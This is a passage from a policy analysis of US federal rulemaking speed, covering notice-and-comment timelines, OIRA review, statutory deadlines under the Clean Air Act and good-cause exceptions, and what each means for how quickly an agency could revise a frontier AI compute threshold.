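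These averages probably understate the wait an agency should expect, because they count only finished rules. Yackee and Yackee left out the roughly one in eight Interior proposals that never became final, and Batkins removed withdrawn rules. A proposal that is abandoned after three years adds nothing to the average, even though the old threshold stayed in force the whole time. Liu's *Rulemakers’ Professional Experience and Rulemaking Efficiency in U.S. Federal Agencies* addresses this by measuring the share of proposals that agencies complete, along with unplanned delays, instead of elapsed time alone.

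The counts also stop at publication, so they leave out the 30 or 60 days before a rule takes effect and any time a court adds afterwards.

### Has rulemaking ossified?

The best-known statement of the ossification thesis, that accumulated reviews and analyses have bogged rulemaking down, is a 1992 article by Thomas McGarity. McGarity dated the change to the mid-1970s, when courts began to examine agencies' reasoning much more closely ("hard look" review). He argued that agencies responded by regulating less, taking longer, and turning to guidance and other informal statements. He noted that the Federal Trade Commission's rules in the 1960s generally took one to two years from the proposal, whereas an average rule in the later period might take five. Richard Pierce, another leading supporter of the thesis, has written that a single rule can occupy a tenth of an agency's staff resources and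 take a decade.

Yackee and Yackee tested this using all 2,792 notice-and-comment rules that the Interior Department proposed between 1950 and 1990, comparing the period before 1976 with the period after. Most of their measures did not support the thesis. The department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period. It completed nearly 88% of its proposals, compared with nearly 89% in the earlier period, and its agencies showed no clear shift towards publishing rules without comment.

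The exception was speed, which fell after 1976. Before then, the department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of the proposal and 90% within a year. Afterwards it finished about 40% within 200 days and 65% within a year. Yackee and Yackee doubt that rulemaking became too slow. They use McGarity's own figures as the standard, by which rulemaking is ossified if most rules take more than two years or a significant number take five. Only 17 of the department's rules, under 1%, took five years or more.

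This evidence has limits. It measures time from the proposal, but an agency that fears a lawsuit will do much of its extra work before then. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge this problem and note that they could not observe rules the department never dared to propose. The department's rules ranged from signs in a Washington park to endangered species, so the average is a poor guide to the expensive, heavily contested rules that worry McGarity and Pierce. At the department's wildlife agency, endangered species rules took much longer than the rest. Pierce replied in the same volume of the journal, insisting that ossification is real.

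In *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (2008), the law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell used agencies' Unified Agenda reports from 1983 to 2003 to study rulemaking across the whole government. Many agencies were still doing a lot of notice-and-comment rulemaking, which O'Connell takes as evidence against serious ossification. But a wide range of agencies were also issuing more binding rules without prior comment, which suggests that they found the ordinary procedure burdensome enough to avoid. O'Connell's data measure how many rules agencies started and finished, and an agency can produce many rules even if each one takes years.

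The Cato article goes further than either and argues that agencies face too few barriers. It does not consider a median of 13 months long for a rule that costs the economy $100 million or more, and it contends that agencies that rush produce worse analysis. Public Citizen looks at many of the same rules and sees workers and consumers going without protection. The two disagree more about whether the rules are worth having than about the measurements.

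On balance, the evidence supports the claim that rulemaking slowed after the mid-1970s and is very slow at a few agencies and for contested rules, but not the claim that the system as a whole has stalled. A rule that takes just under two years would pass Yackee and Yackee's test. That standard was reasonable for park rules and trade practices, but it is too generous for frontier AI. At METR's recent rate, task horizons would grow 64-fold in two years, and eightfold even in the 12 months that the median rule takes. Agencies may therefore still be too slow for AI even if the ossification thesis is wrong.

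### What the time buys

Part of the added time goes into explaining rules. The average final rule from the Interior Department's National Park Service grew from 849 words before 1976 to 4,014 afterwards. In 1959 the agency could dismiss the public's views with a sentence saying it had considered all relevant matters. Its 1986 rule on structures and signs in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, came with a summary of the comments and a response that ran to nearly 6,000 words. Agencies can answer similar comments together and skip immaterial ones.

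Layne describes how comments can also alert an agency to compliance problems and unintended consequences while it can still change the rule. Comments also enter the record that a court will examine if somebody sues. They matter more than usual for AI because developers hold so much of the evidence, but developers also have the strongest interest in a weak rule. Layne grants that special interests may be overrepresented among commenters. Short comment periods make this worse, since a large trade association can respond in a month more easily than a small firm or a volunteer group.

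The SEC saved little time by shortening its comment periods. Under Gary Gensler, its chair during the Biden administration, it proposed 52 rules in two and a half years, more than under either of the two previous chairs Layne compares. Comment periods averaged 47 days, nearly 20% less than under earlier chairs, which saved about 11 days a rule. The shorter periods drew complaints from both parties in Congress and lawsuits over the agency's procedure. The SEC's inspector general also reported staff concerns about less public feedback and a greater risk of losing in court. Cutting a comment period from 60 days to 30 takes only a month off a process with a median length of twelve months. Most of the time is spent on internal work, outside review and responding to public comments.

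Proposed rules can change substantially before they become final. *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, a March 2026 post by Leahey on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, compared 954 proposed rules with their final versions, using Federal Register documents from 2016 to 2026. Leahey used software to pick out sentences that tell someone what they must, must not or may do. Only 32% of the proposed duties appeared in the final rule in recognizable form. About 13,700 disappeared, about 2,050 survived in modified form, and the final rules added about 6,700 with no counterpart in the proposal. The survival rate was 57% at the Treasury and 19% at the Interior Department.

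These figures show that the text of a proposal is a poor predictor of the text of the final rule, but they don't show why the text changed. Public comments are one possible cause, but White House reviewers, a new administration or the agency itself can also change a draft. The software compares wording, as Leahey makes clear, so a duty that an agency kept in substance but thoroughly rewrote can count as removed.

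Developers could in principle begin to comply with a rule when it is proposed. But if most of its specific duties are likely to be rewritten or dropped before it is final, a careful company will wait, and the rule will have little effect until it becomes binding.

A revision that changes only one number is simpler. It has few duties to rewrite, and the useful comments would be about whether the number is right. A developer might point out, for example, that the agency's method of counting computation misses models trained on the output of other models. If task horizons double every four months, they grow by about 19% during a 30-day comment period. Such a short delay is worth accepting to find the mistake before the rule takes effect, because fixing it afterwards would require another rulemaking.

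## White House review of significant rules

The White House reviews most of the important rules under *Executive Order 12866* (1993), which Bill Clinton signed and later presidents have amended but kept. The APA gives the White House no role in rulemaking. An agency generally may not publish a significant rule, proposed or final, until OIRA has finished reviewing it. Reviews now take about two and a half months on average, but a few have taken years.

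### From submission to clearance

The order calls a rule significant if it is likely to do any of four things: affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harm a sector, jobs, the environment or public safety; conflict with another agency's plans; change the cost of benefit, fee or loan programs; or "raise novel legal or policy issues". Almost any first rule on AI thresholds would meet the fourth criterion, however little it cost.

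Agencies start by sending OIRA a list of the rules they plan, marking those they consider significant. OIRA has 10 working days to mark others as significant, and it can waive review of any that the agency marked. An agency with an established method for updating its threshold might therefore be able to list a routine change as not significant and make it without review if OIRA doesn't object.

For a significant rule, the agency submits the draft text, the reasons for it and an assessment of its costs and benefits. If the rule is "economically significant" (in the $100 million category), the agency must also quantify the costs and benefits as far as it can and compare the rule with alternatives. An AI regulator could probably estimate what a rule would cost developers, but it would find it much harder to put a value on a slightly lower chance of catastrophe.

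OIRA then has 90 days to review the rule. The limit drops to 45 days if OIRA has already reviewed the same information and the facts have not materially changed. An AI regulator would struggle to meet that condition because AI can change so much between a proposal and a final rule.

The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA, can extend the limit once by up to 30 days. The agency head can also request an extension, and the order sets no maximum length for it. Most agency heads serve at the President's pleasure, so they may find it hard to refuse if OIRA suggests they ask for more time.

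If OIRA has not returned the rule by the deadline, the order lets the agency publish it. But the order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so nobody can sue OIRA for breaking the 90-day limit, and in practice enforcement depends on the President.

OIRA can clear a rule, often with changes, or return it with a letter explaining its objections. An agency can also withdraw the rule, and the order doesn't require an explanation. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* counts 450 completed reviews in 2025. None ended in a return, but 86 ended in withdrawal, though some of the withdrawn rules were probably left over from the Biden administration.

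Agencies also discuss drafts with OIRA before formally submitting them. The 90-day review period doesn't start until submission, so official review times exclude these discussions. The Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse* describes informal reviews that often lasted many months or even years.

### How long reviews take

The main study of OIRA's delays is a 2013 report by Curtis Copeland for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure. Copeland interviewed senior officials from 11 agencies and departments, who spoke anonymously. ACUS's *Improving the Timeliness of OIRA Regulatory Review* (2013), a statement that draws on the report, gives an average review time of 50 days for 1994 to 2011, 79 days for 2012 and 140 days for the first half of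 2013. About four dozen of the reviews completed in 2013 had taken more than a year.

Crews (2026), in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, brings the figures up to date from OIRA's own database. These are the averages for selected years:

| Year | Reviews completed | Days, economically significant rules | Days, other rules | Days, all rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1994 | 831 | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| 2011 | 740 | 51 | 60 | 58 |
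| 2012 | 424 | 69 | 81 | 79 |
| 2013 | 418 | 121 | 143 | 137 |
| 2014 | 452 | 106 | 134 | 127 |
| 2015 | 415 | 84 | 90 | 88 |
| 2021 | 503 | 58 | 60 | 59 |
| 2025 | 449 | 40 | 89 | 78 |

The officials Copeland interviewed gave several reasons for the jump in 2012 and 2013. Some said people in the White House worried about issuing costly or controversial rules in an election year. Others said reviews by other agencies and White House offices were taking longer, or that OIRA kept rules it might have sent back because it was reluctant to send return letters. Officials and outside observers, including former OIRA employees, also pointed to OIRA's shrinking staff.

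The yearly averages are misleading about when the delays happened. Susan Dudley, a former OIRA administrator, explains that OIRA records the length of a review only when the review ends. Rules stuck at OIRA in 2012 therefore didn't affect that year's average, but raised the 2013 average when they came out. By 2013 OIRA was already reviewing new submissions faster. Only 10% of the reviews that began between September 2012 and February 2013 took more than six months, compared with nearly 30% of those that ended in the first half of 2013.

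The best-known long review concerned silica, a mineral dust that causes lung disease. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration sent OIRA its draft proposal in February 2011 and could not announce it until August 2013, 30 months later. The review lasted about ten times the 90-day limit, though it was only a small part of the time the whole standard took. At METR's recent rate, AI task horizons would grow about 180-fold in 30 months. When the agency submitted the final rule in December 2015, OIRA cleared it in about three months. The reviewers already knew the rule, which must have helped, and the administration was entering its last year and had good reason to finish.

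Some reviews still take longer than 90 days. On 8 September 2026, 24 of the first 114 entries in OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) were more than 90 days old. The oldest, a proposal on standards for preventing prison rape, had been there for almost a year. A list of pending rules overstates how common long reviews are, because slow rules stay on it longer, but it shows that an agency cannot count on the 90-day limit.

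### What has changed since 2025

Until 2025, Congress could exempt a regulator's rules from OIRA review by making the regulator an independent agency, such as the SEC, which the President does not direct in the same way as a cabinet department. In February 2025, Donald Trump signed an order (Federal Register, 2025) that requires independent agencies to submit their significant rules as well. The order exempts only the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. According to Ballotpedia, OIRA later reviewed a Federal Communications Commission rule for the first time since 1982.

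Beyond review, the order requires independent agencies to consult the White House on their priorities and get its clearance for their strategic plans. They may not adopt a reading of the law that contradicts the President's or the Attorney General's. OMB can adjust how they spend their budgets and, where the law allows, bar spending on particular activities. A President who opposed a stricter AI threshold could therefore stop an independent commission from working on one before a draft reached OIRA.

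The order justifies this control by arguing that the President is elected and the commissioners are not. That is a serious argument for a decision as important as which AI models the government oversees. But this control means that an independent AI commission would no longer protect threshold revisions from changes of administration. A President who wanted a quick revision could push it through, but the next one could just as easily block it.

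A second change sped up review of deregulatory rules. An October 2025 OMB memo set a presumptive review limit of 28 days for deregulatory rules supported by a factual record, and 14 days for repealing or revising rules the agency considers plainly unlawful, according to Arnold & Porter's *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push to Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025). OIRA's acting head Jeffrey Clark, who wrote the memo, complained that the "ossification of the regulatory process" was burdening the administration's agenda, as The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) reports.

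Raising an AI threshold would presumably qualify for the 28-day review, since it frees companies from duties. Lowering one to catch dangerous models that fall below it would not, so an agency would have to use the 90-day review. Two 28-day reviews would extend the 74-day minimum for notice and comment to 130 days, during which task horizons would roughly double at METR's recent rate. Two 90-day reviews would extend it to 254 days, during which task horizons would more than quadruple.

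The shorter limits are not guaranteed either. The National Law Review notes that the memo is guidance without the force of law. A later administration could drop it. On OIRA's September 2026 list, a final rule repealing carbon standards for power plants had been under review for 117 days.

Joe Biden raised the cost threshold for economically significant rules from $100 million to $200 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Executive Order Seeks to Update Regulatory Review Process*, and Donald Trump restored the $100 million figure, according to CEI's *The week in regulations* (2026). The threshold affects how much analysis an AI rule would need, but probably not whether OIRA reviews it. A rule that made a few more developers publish safety plans would probably cost well under $100 million a year, while one that held back leading models for government testing could easily cost more.

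### Is OIRA to blame for the delay?

Critics have long accused OIRA of obstruction. The Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholars ACUS Recommendations to OIRA Fall Short* argues that OIRA's reviews served largely to delay and weaken rules under Ronald Reagan and George W. Bush, and that the delays got significantly worse under Barack Obama.

OIRA's formal reviews account for only a small part of the time that slow rules take. At the 2025 average, two reviews take about five months, roughly a tenth of the four years that GAO's sample of rules took from the start of work. The agencies themselves are responsible for much of the rest. In a memo signed the same day as the 1993 order, Clinton described an agency that needed an 18-foot flow chart to show its internal review process.

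Five months of White House review matters much more for a revision that is supposed to be quick. If an agency had a new threshold ready and moved as fast as the APA allows, the two reviews would take about twice as long as all the other steps combined.

It is harder to say how much OIRA is to blame for a long review. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* notes that review time varies with a rule's complexity, novelty and the interest it attracts. A difficult rule would take longer to review even if nobody in the White House wanted to delay it, and an AI threshold is likely to be new, technical and closely watched.

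The difficulty of the rules doesn't explain the pattern in OIRA's data very well, however. Completed reviews fell from 740 in 2011 to 424 in 2012, while the average review time rose by more than a third. Rules are unlikely to have become that much harder in a year, and the officials' accounts of election-year caution fit the timing. If complexity were the main cause, economically significant rules would also take longer than other rules, since they come with more analysis. But they took less time in most of the years in the table, and less than half as long in 2025. The most likely explanation is that OIRA moves quickly on rules the White House wants. The 28-day limit on reviews of deregulatory rules is consistent with this, although OIRA may simply be checking those rules less thoroughly.

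A long review can also end without a rule. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew two rules on chemicals after long reviews (Shaffer, 2013, *Maybe not surprising, but still upsetting*).

The case for review is that it catches problems while they are still easy to fix. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2016) reports a general consensus among a group of former OIRA heads that central review can improve coordination between agencies. This could matter a great deal for AI, since the Commerce Department might choose a threshold that conflicts with the Defense Department's plans for buying AI systems, or overlook what the intelligence agencies know about foreign models. Settling such a dispute before publication may take less time than proposing the rule again.

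Review does change rules. GAO found changes in 10 of the 12 rules in its sample that went through OIRA, and about half of those involved the text of the regulation. This doesn't show that the changes improved the rules. Supporters can also argue that reviewed rules should survive more often in court, because OIRA looks for some of the same gaps in reasoning that judges do. This is plausible but hard to test, because until 2025 the main rules available for comparison came from independent agencies, which differ from the rest of the government in many ways besides review.

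For a first AI rule, which would set definitions and affect several departments, review is probably worth a few months. Repeating the full process is harder to justify when the agency is only updating a number by a method that OIRA has already approved. OIRA could exempt such updates as a category, or waive review case by case. Congress could also exempt them by statute, since the executive order applies only as far as the law permits. In an emergency, the order lets an agency notify OIRA as soon as possible and follow the usual steps only as far as practicable. A statutory exemption would be the most dependable option, because the others require the cooperation of whoever is President when the threshold needs to change.

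## Statutory deadlines and the air quality standards

Congress can order an agency to act by a certain date. Section 109(d) of the Clean Air Act is the best test of whether this works for a threshold. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its national air quality standards every five years. The standards limit the concentration of six common pollutants in outdoor air: ozone, particulate matter (soot), lead, carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and sulfur dioxide. Like a compute threshold, each limit is a number in a regulation that is supposed to change as the evidence does. EPA has missed the deadline far more often than it has met it, and it did not change the lead standard for 30 years.

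### The steps of a review

EPA starts each review with a plan that sets the scope and schedule. Staff then collect the research on the pollutant's effects and judge its strength in an integrated science assessment. A risk assessment estimates how much harm people would suffer under the present limit and possible alternatives, and a policy assessment uses the findings to set out options for the head of the agency. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, comments on the drafts. EPA files the documents from its soot reviews under much the same headings.

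The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final decision only after that. This last part is not unusually slow, given that the median for all agencies is 12 months. EPA's *2015 National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) for Ozone* dates the proposal to December 2014 and the final rule to October 2015, ten months later. EPA issued its next ozone decision in 2020, five months after the proposal. For soot, EPA took eight months in 2020 and 13 months for the revision it finished in 2024.

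Most of the time between decisions therefore passes before the proposal. An AI regulator would need a similar science stage to work out which capabilities are dangerous and how much computation they now require. Congress could not shorten that work much by cutting the comment period.

### Five years on paper

EPA's *Timeline of Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* and its similar timelines for lead and particulate matter list the decisions since the first standards. Ozone limits are in parts per million (ppm), and the others are in micrograms per cubic meter (µg/m³).

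| Pollutant | Final decision | Result | Years since previous decision |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Ozone | February 1979 | Raised from 0.08 to 0.12 ppm | 7.8 |
| Ozone | March 1993 | No change | 14.1 |
| Ozone | July 1997 | 0.08 ppm, averaged over eight hours instead of one | 4.4 |
| Ozone | March 2008 | Lowered to 0.075 ppm | 10.7 |
| Ozone | October 2015 | Lowered to 0.070 ppm | 7.6 |
| Ozone | December 2020 | No change | 5.2 |
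| Soot | July 1987 | New limits for particles under 10 microns | 16.2 |
| Soot | July 1997 | First limits for fine particles, 15 µg/m³ a year | 10.0 |
| Soot | October 2006 | Daily fine-particle limit lowered from 65 to 35 µg/m³ | 9.2 |
| Soot | January 2013 | Annual limit lowered from 15 to 12 µg/m³ | 6.2 |
| Soot | December 2020 | No change | 7.9 |
| Soot | March 2024 | Annual limit lowered from 12 to 9 µg/m³ | 3.2 |
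| Lead | November 2008 | Lowered from 1.5 to 0.15 µg/m³ | 30.1 |
| Lead | October 2016 | No change | 7.9 |

Only two of these decisions came within five years of the previous one. The Act's five-year intervals run from the end of 1980, so EPA could treat the ozone decision of December 2020 as on time. EPA (2020) announced in its press release that it had met the deadline for only the second time in the Act's history.

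The lead standard shows how long a limit can last after an agency starts to reconsider it. EPA issued the first standard in October 1978, ten months after proposing it. EPA's *Lead (Pb) Air Quality Standards* lists an advance notice of a new rulemaking in May 1984, but the limit stayed the same for another 24 years, until EPA cut it by 90%. EPA was also working on lead by other means, including a broad 1991 strategy for reducing exposure, so the old limit was not the public's only protection.

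A review can also leave the standard unchanged. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) explains that section 109(d) requires "a thorough review", followed by whatever revisions "may be appropriate". EPA has reviewed the carbon monoxide standard three times since 1971 and kept it each time. Keeping a standard can be the right decision if the evidence has not changed. But an AI regulator required to review the 10^26 threshold could comply by publishing a finding that the threshold was still appropriate, and a regulator reluctant to act probably would do so.

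A five-year cycle would be far too slow for AI even if the agency kept to it. At the recent rate METR measured, task horizons would double 15 times between reviews, growing about 33,000-fold. Congress could set a one-year deadline instead, but the staff would then have a fifth of the time for the same steps.

### Lawsuits and the real timetable

When EPA misses a review deadline, the old standard stays in force, and somebody has to sue to enforce the deadline. The Clean Air Act allows citizen suits, in which private groups or states ask a federal court to make the agency perform a mandatory duty.

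A court can order the agency to decide but cannot tell it what to decide, and a rule issued late is as binding as one issued on time. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay* (2013) concludes that the only remedy is essentially another deadline. Often the two sides settle on dates in a consent decree, an agreement that a judge approves and can enforce. The agency's staff then work to the schedule set through the lawsuit, and the five-year interval matters mainly because it gives people grounds to sue.

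A statutory deadline still helps people who sue over delay. Open Casebook, an online law text, notes that suits over unreasonable delay are very hard to win unless a statute sets a specific date. Without the deadline in section 109(d), a group that wanted a new lead standard would have had to persuade a judge that EPA's priorities were unreasonable. Because the deadline existed, a judge ordered a review, and the Congressional Research Service's *Revising the National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Lead* (2010) describes the tenfold cut in the standard that followed in 2008.

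A lawsuit can also leave a standard unchanged. The American Lung Association sued over the ozone standard in 1991, when 371 counties exceeded the limit and newer research suggested that even permitted levels were harmful, according to EPA's *History of Ground-level Ozone Standards*. In March 1993 the agency decided that no revision was warranted.

The soot standard shows how long a delay can last even when plaintiffs sue promptly and win. After EPA changes a standard, it has two years to designate the areas that violate it, and state and local governments don't have to plan how those areas will comply until it does. EPA adopted the tighter limit on 7 February 2024 and missed the designation deadline two years later. Health groups and states sued in April 2026 and won in July, as Earthjustice's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* reports. The judge gave EPA until 6 February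 2027, about five months later than some plaintiffs had requested. Even if EPA meets the new date, the designations will be a year late.

This system works only if someone who expects to like the result is willing to sue. In April 2026 the reviews of five of the six pollutants, all except soot, were overdue, and nobody was suing to speed them up, according to Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's survey of the litigation. The firm's explanation is that environmental groups, which usually bring these suits, would rather have no review than one by the current administration. The ozone review had been due in 2025, and EPA had not yet published its plan for it.

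An AI deadline would have the same weakness, because both safety groups and large developers could prefer an outdated threshold to the risk of a worse one. Safety groups would be slow to sue an agency that they expected to raise the threshold, and developers would have little reason to hurry a decision that might lower it.

### Deadlines across the government

EPA is not unusual in missing statutory deadlines. Federal agencies missed more than 1,400 of them between 1995 and 2014, over half of those that Congress set, according to Sylvester (2024). Deadlines may still help, since some late rules might have taken even longer without one. The figure also counts a rule that is a week late the same as one that is ten years late, and Congress may reserve deadlines for rules that it expects an agency to neglect. But agencies miss deadlines too often for anyone to plan on a rule being on time.

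Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, treat deadlines as a basic way of controlling agencies, one that scholars had largely overlooked. They studied how long agency actions with deadlines take, whether agencies under a deadline use other procedures, and how much the public participates. All three matter because an agency can meet a deadline by dropping steps that would have caught mistakes, such as the comment period.

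Deadlines also take staff away from other work. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* notes that they can "reshuffle agency priorities", and that several departments have had hundreds of them over the years. A 1984 hazardous waste law alone gave EPA at least 44, according to Mastrodimos (2023). A deadline helps the rule it applies to, partly by drawing staff from rules without one, but staff who face dozens of deadlines get little guidance from them on what to do first. An AI office with a legal deadline for its compute threshold and none for its incident reporting rule would probably finish the threshold sooner and the reporting rule later.

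A recent case from cybersecurity is closer to AI. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which will require many companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The duties don't start until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finishes a rule specifying who must report and what.

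CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for the final rule. In July 2026, observers expected the rule by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), which lists scheduling problems from a Department of Homeland Security shutdown among the causes of delay. The draft reached the White House on 1 October. It was still under review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). By then the rule was 13 months late, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. AI task horizons would have grown more than ninefold in those 13 months at the recent rate measured by METR.

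The disputes were mostly about scope. Many commenters wanted CISA to cover fewer companies, ask for less and fit the rule to companies' existing reporting duties. The White House's cyber director said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to those duties, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

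Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, sees CIRCIA as a warning for AI law. Four years after it passed, the government had not settled which cyber incidents companies must report, and OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework relies on the phrase "critical safety incident". The comparison is fair for a first AI rule, which would have to define its terms, but the air quality standards are a better guide to a later change to one number.

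### When agencies do move quickly

EPA has made some air quality decisions quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020) notes that the ozone review completed on time in 2020 followed a plan EPA announced in 2018 to speed up its reviews. The agency's leadership wanted to finish and left the standard unchanged, so no company or state had to do anything new. The review shows that EPA can meet the deadline, but it is little evidence of whether the agency can change a standard that quickly.

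The 2024 soot revision is better evidence of that, and no deadline required it. Section 109(d) also lets EPA revise a standard "earlier or more frequently" than every five years. According to DieselNet's *US EPA finalizes stronger air quality standards for particulate matter* (2024), the Biden administration announced in June 2021 that it would reconsider the December 2020 decision. It issued the new limit 32 months later. EPA saved time by adding a supplement on recent studies to its 2019 science assessment instead of writing a new one. It changed only one soot limit, the annual limit for fine particles.

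Industry groups and several states argued that this shortcut was illegal because every revision needs a thorough review, and EPA took their side after the change of administration. In June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the argument, reasoning that repeating the full review each time would keep EPA "from responding promptly to changes in the relevant science" (quoted in Vargas). In August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other groups asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Chemnick 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*).

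In both cases, the agency's leaders wanted the result. For the 2024 revision, the agency also had most of the evidence ready and a narrow question to answer. For the 2008 lead revision, the pressure came from a court order instead. A statutory deadline seems to work when somebody with power over the agency cares about it, and to do much less on its own. An AI statute could copy the most useful part of section 109(d) by letting the agency change one number at any time on the evidence relevant to that number. The agency would still have to be much faster than EPA was with soot, since task horizons would grow 256-fold in 32 months at METR's recent rate.

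The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that Congress can also attach a penalty to a missed deadline if timing matters most. One such penalty is the "hammer" provision, a default rule that takes effect if the agency has not acted by its deadline. The R Street Institute (2018) lists it among Congress's ways of constraining agencies. The default determines who gains from delay. If an AI law lowered the threshold automatically whenever the regulator was late, developers would have a strong reason to want a decision on time. The default in OpenAI's proposal would instead favor developers when the regulator is late. A federal center would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but if it had not finished by the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

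## Rules issued before public comment

An agency with "good cause" can issue a binding rule before the public has commented on it. For an AI threshold, this could cut a process of a year or more to roughly the time needed to draft the rule. But courts accept good cause mainly for documented emergencies, so it is a poor way to keep a threshold up to date.

### Ways to act without prior comment

The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) describes how courts read the three grounds for good cause. Comment is unnecessary when the agency has no choice about what to do, or when the change is too minor to interest the public. It is impracticable when waiting would stop the agency from doing its job in time, usually because people could be hurt in the meantime. It is contrary to the public interest when taking comment would itself do harm,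 for example because companies would rush to do what the rule will forbid. The last two grounds overlap, and courts rarely separate them.

Agencies that claim good cause often issue an interim final rule. It binds companies as soon as it is published, and the agency takes comments afterwards. The agency usually promises to answer them and issue a final version, but the interim rule stays in full force until the agency does so.

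A direct final rule is meant for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. The agency publishes the rule and invites comments, and the rule takes effect if no one objects. If someone does object, the agency normally withdraws the rule and starts the ordinary process. A single developer could therefore block a direct final rule that lowered an AI threshold.

In February 2024, the Department of Energy issued efficiency standards for stoves as a direct final rule, under a statute that allows such rules for appliances. Several states objected on the last day for comments, but the department kept the rule. A federal appeals court ruled for the states in August 2026. Judge Oldham (2026), in *State of Mississippi v. DOE*, explained that the statute required the department to withdraw the rule if the comments might provide a reasonable basis for doing so.

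Guidance needs no prior comment either, because it binds no one. An agency could publish guidance tomorrow asking developers just below the threshold to test their models, but the developers could refuse. The APA also exempts rules that involve military or foreign affairs functions, which matters mostly for export controls.

A separate good-cause exception lets an agency waive the 30-day wait before a final rule takes effect. Some courts apply a looser test to this exception, weighing the need for immediate action against the time companies need to prepare. The Commerce Department waived the wait in October 2023 for an interim rule barring sales of certain AI chips to China, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. An agency that wrongly waives only this wait risks little, since courts have postponed such rules by the missing 30 days. But the waiver covers only the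 APA's wait, so the 180 days that the FRONTIER Act would require for threshold changes would presumably still apply.

An agency with good cause can also skip the 60-day wait for major rules and the small-business analysis, which the law requires only for rules that start with a proposal.

### How often agencies skip comment

Agencies often issue rules without prior public comment. In a 2012 study, GAO examined a random sample of rules from 2003 to 2010 and estimated that agencies published no proposal for about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules. Among the rules without a proposal, agencies cited good cause for 77% of the major rules and 61% of the others. About 27% of all rules in each category therefore relied on good cause.

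Many of the rules issued without a proposal were technical corrections or carried out detailed instructions from Congress, so these figures don't mean that an AI agency could skip comment whenever it liked. GAO looked closely at 123 of the major rules in this group. For 84 of them, the agency pointed to a statute that allowed or required it to skip the proposal, dictated the rule's content, or set a deadline that left too little time for a proposal.

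Agencies asked for comments afterwards on 77 of the 123 rules, but for 26 of those they neither responded to the comments nor issued a follow-up rule. One of the 26 defined "pre-existing condition" for the Affordable Care Act and drew 4,627 comments. Interim rules also tend to become permanent. An American Action Forum analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service found that agencies never issued a final version of 69% of interim rules under Barack Obama and 82% in Donald Trump's first term.

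GAO found that agencies often improved their rules when they responded to comments. Seidenfeld (2023, *Administrative Law Review*) warns that a final rule that follows an interim one may be worse than a rule that was opened to comment before it was issued. An agency that has defended a number in public may be reluctant to change it, and developers will have started to plan around it.

### What persuades a court

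Danger to life is the most persuasive reason for skipping public comment. In November 2021 the federal health department issued an emergency rule requiring COVID-19 vaccination for staff at health facilities that take Medicare and Medicaid money. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted that an expected surge in cases justified skipping comment. It also rejected the argument that taking two months to prepare the rule undermined the department's claim of urgency. In an earlier case, another court allowed immediate safety rules for helicopter tours in Hawaii after seven fatal accidents in nine months.

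Harm to a company's finances is a much less persuasive reason to skip public comment. In 2001 the EPA set a strict limit on nitrogen oxide from heavy truck engines and gave manufacturers until 2010 to meet it. Navistar chose a technology that failed to meet the limit and relied on emission credits it had saved. In October 2011 it told the EPA that its credits would run out the following year. In January 2012 the EPA responded with an interim final rule that let manufacturers sell noncompliant engines for a penalty of $1,919 each. Competitors that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on compliance sued.

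In *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Brown (2012) found that the EPA's rule addressed no emergency except the one "facing Navistar's bottom line". The EPA also argued that comment was unnecessary because it had only put numbers into an existing formula. Brown replied that this did not explain how the agency had decided to offer penalties at all, which Navistar's competitors also disputed. She added that the rule's temporary status did not excuse the lack of comment, since agencies could then avoid comment by calling any rule "interim".

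The predicted emergency had also been slow to arrive. The EPA had estimated that Navistar might have only three or four months of credits left, but the company was still using them seven months after its warning. The court vacated the rule, removing its legal effect. According to the D.C. Circuit (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington, the EPA replaced it within three months, this time after notice and comment. The court vacated the replacement too, because the EPA had not given adequate notice of a change to one of its criteria, according to Justia's *Daimler Trucks North America LLC, et al. v. EPA* (2013).

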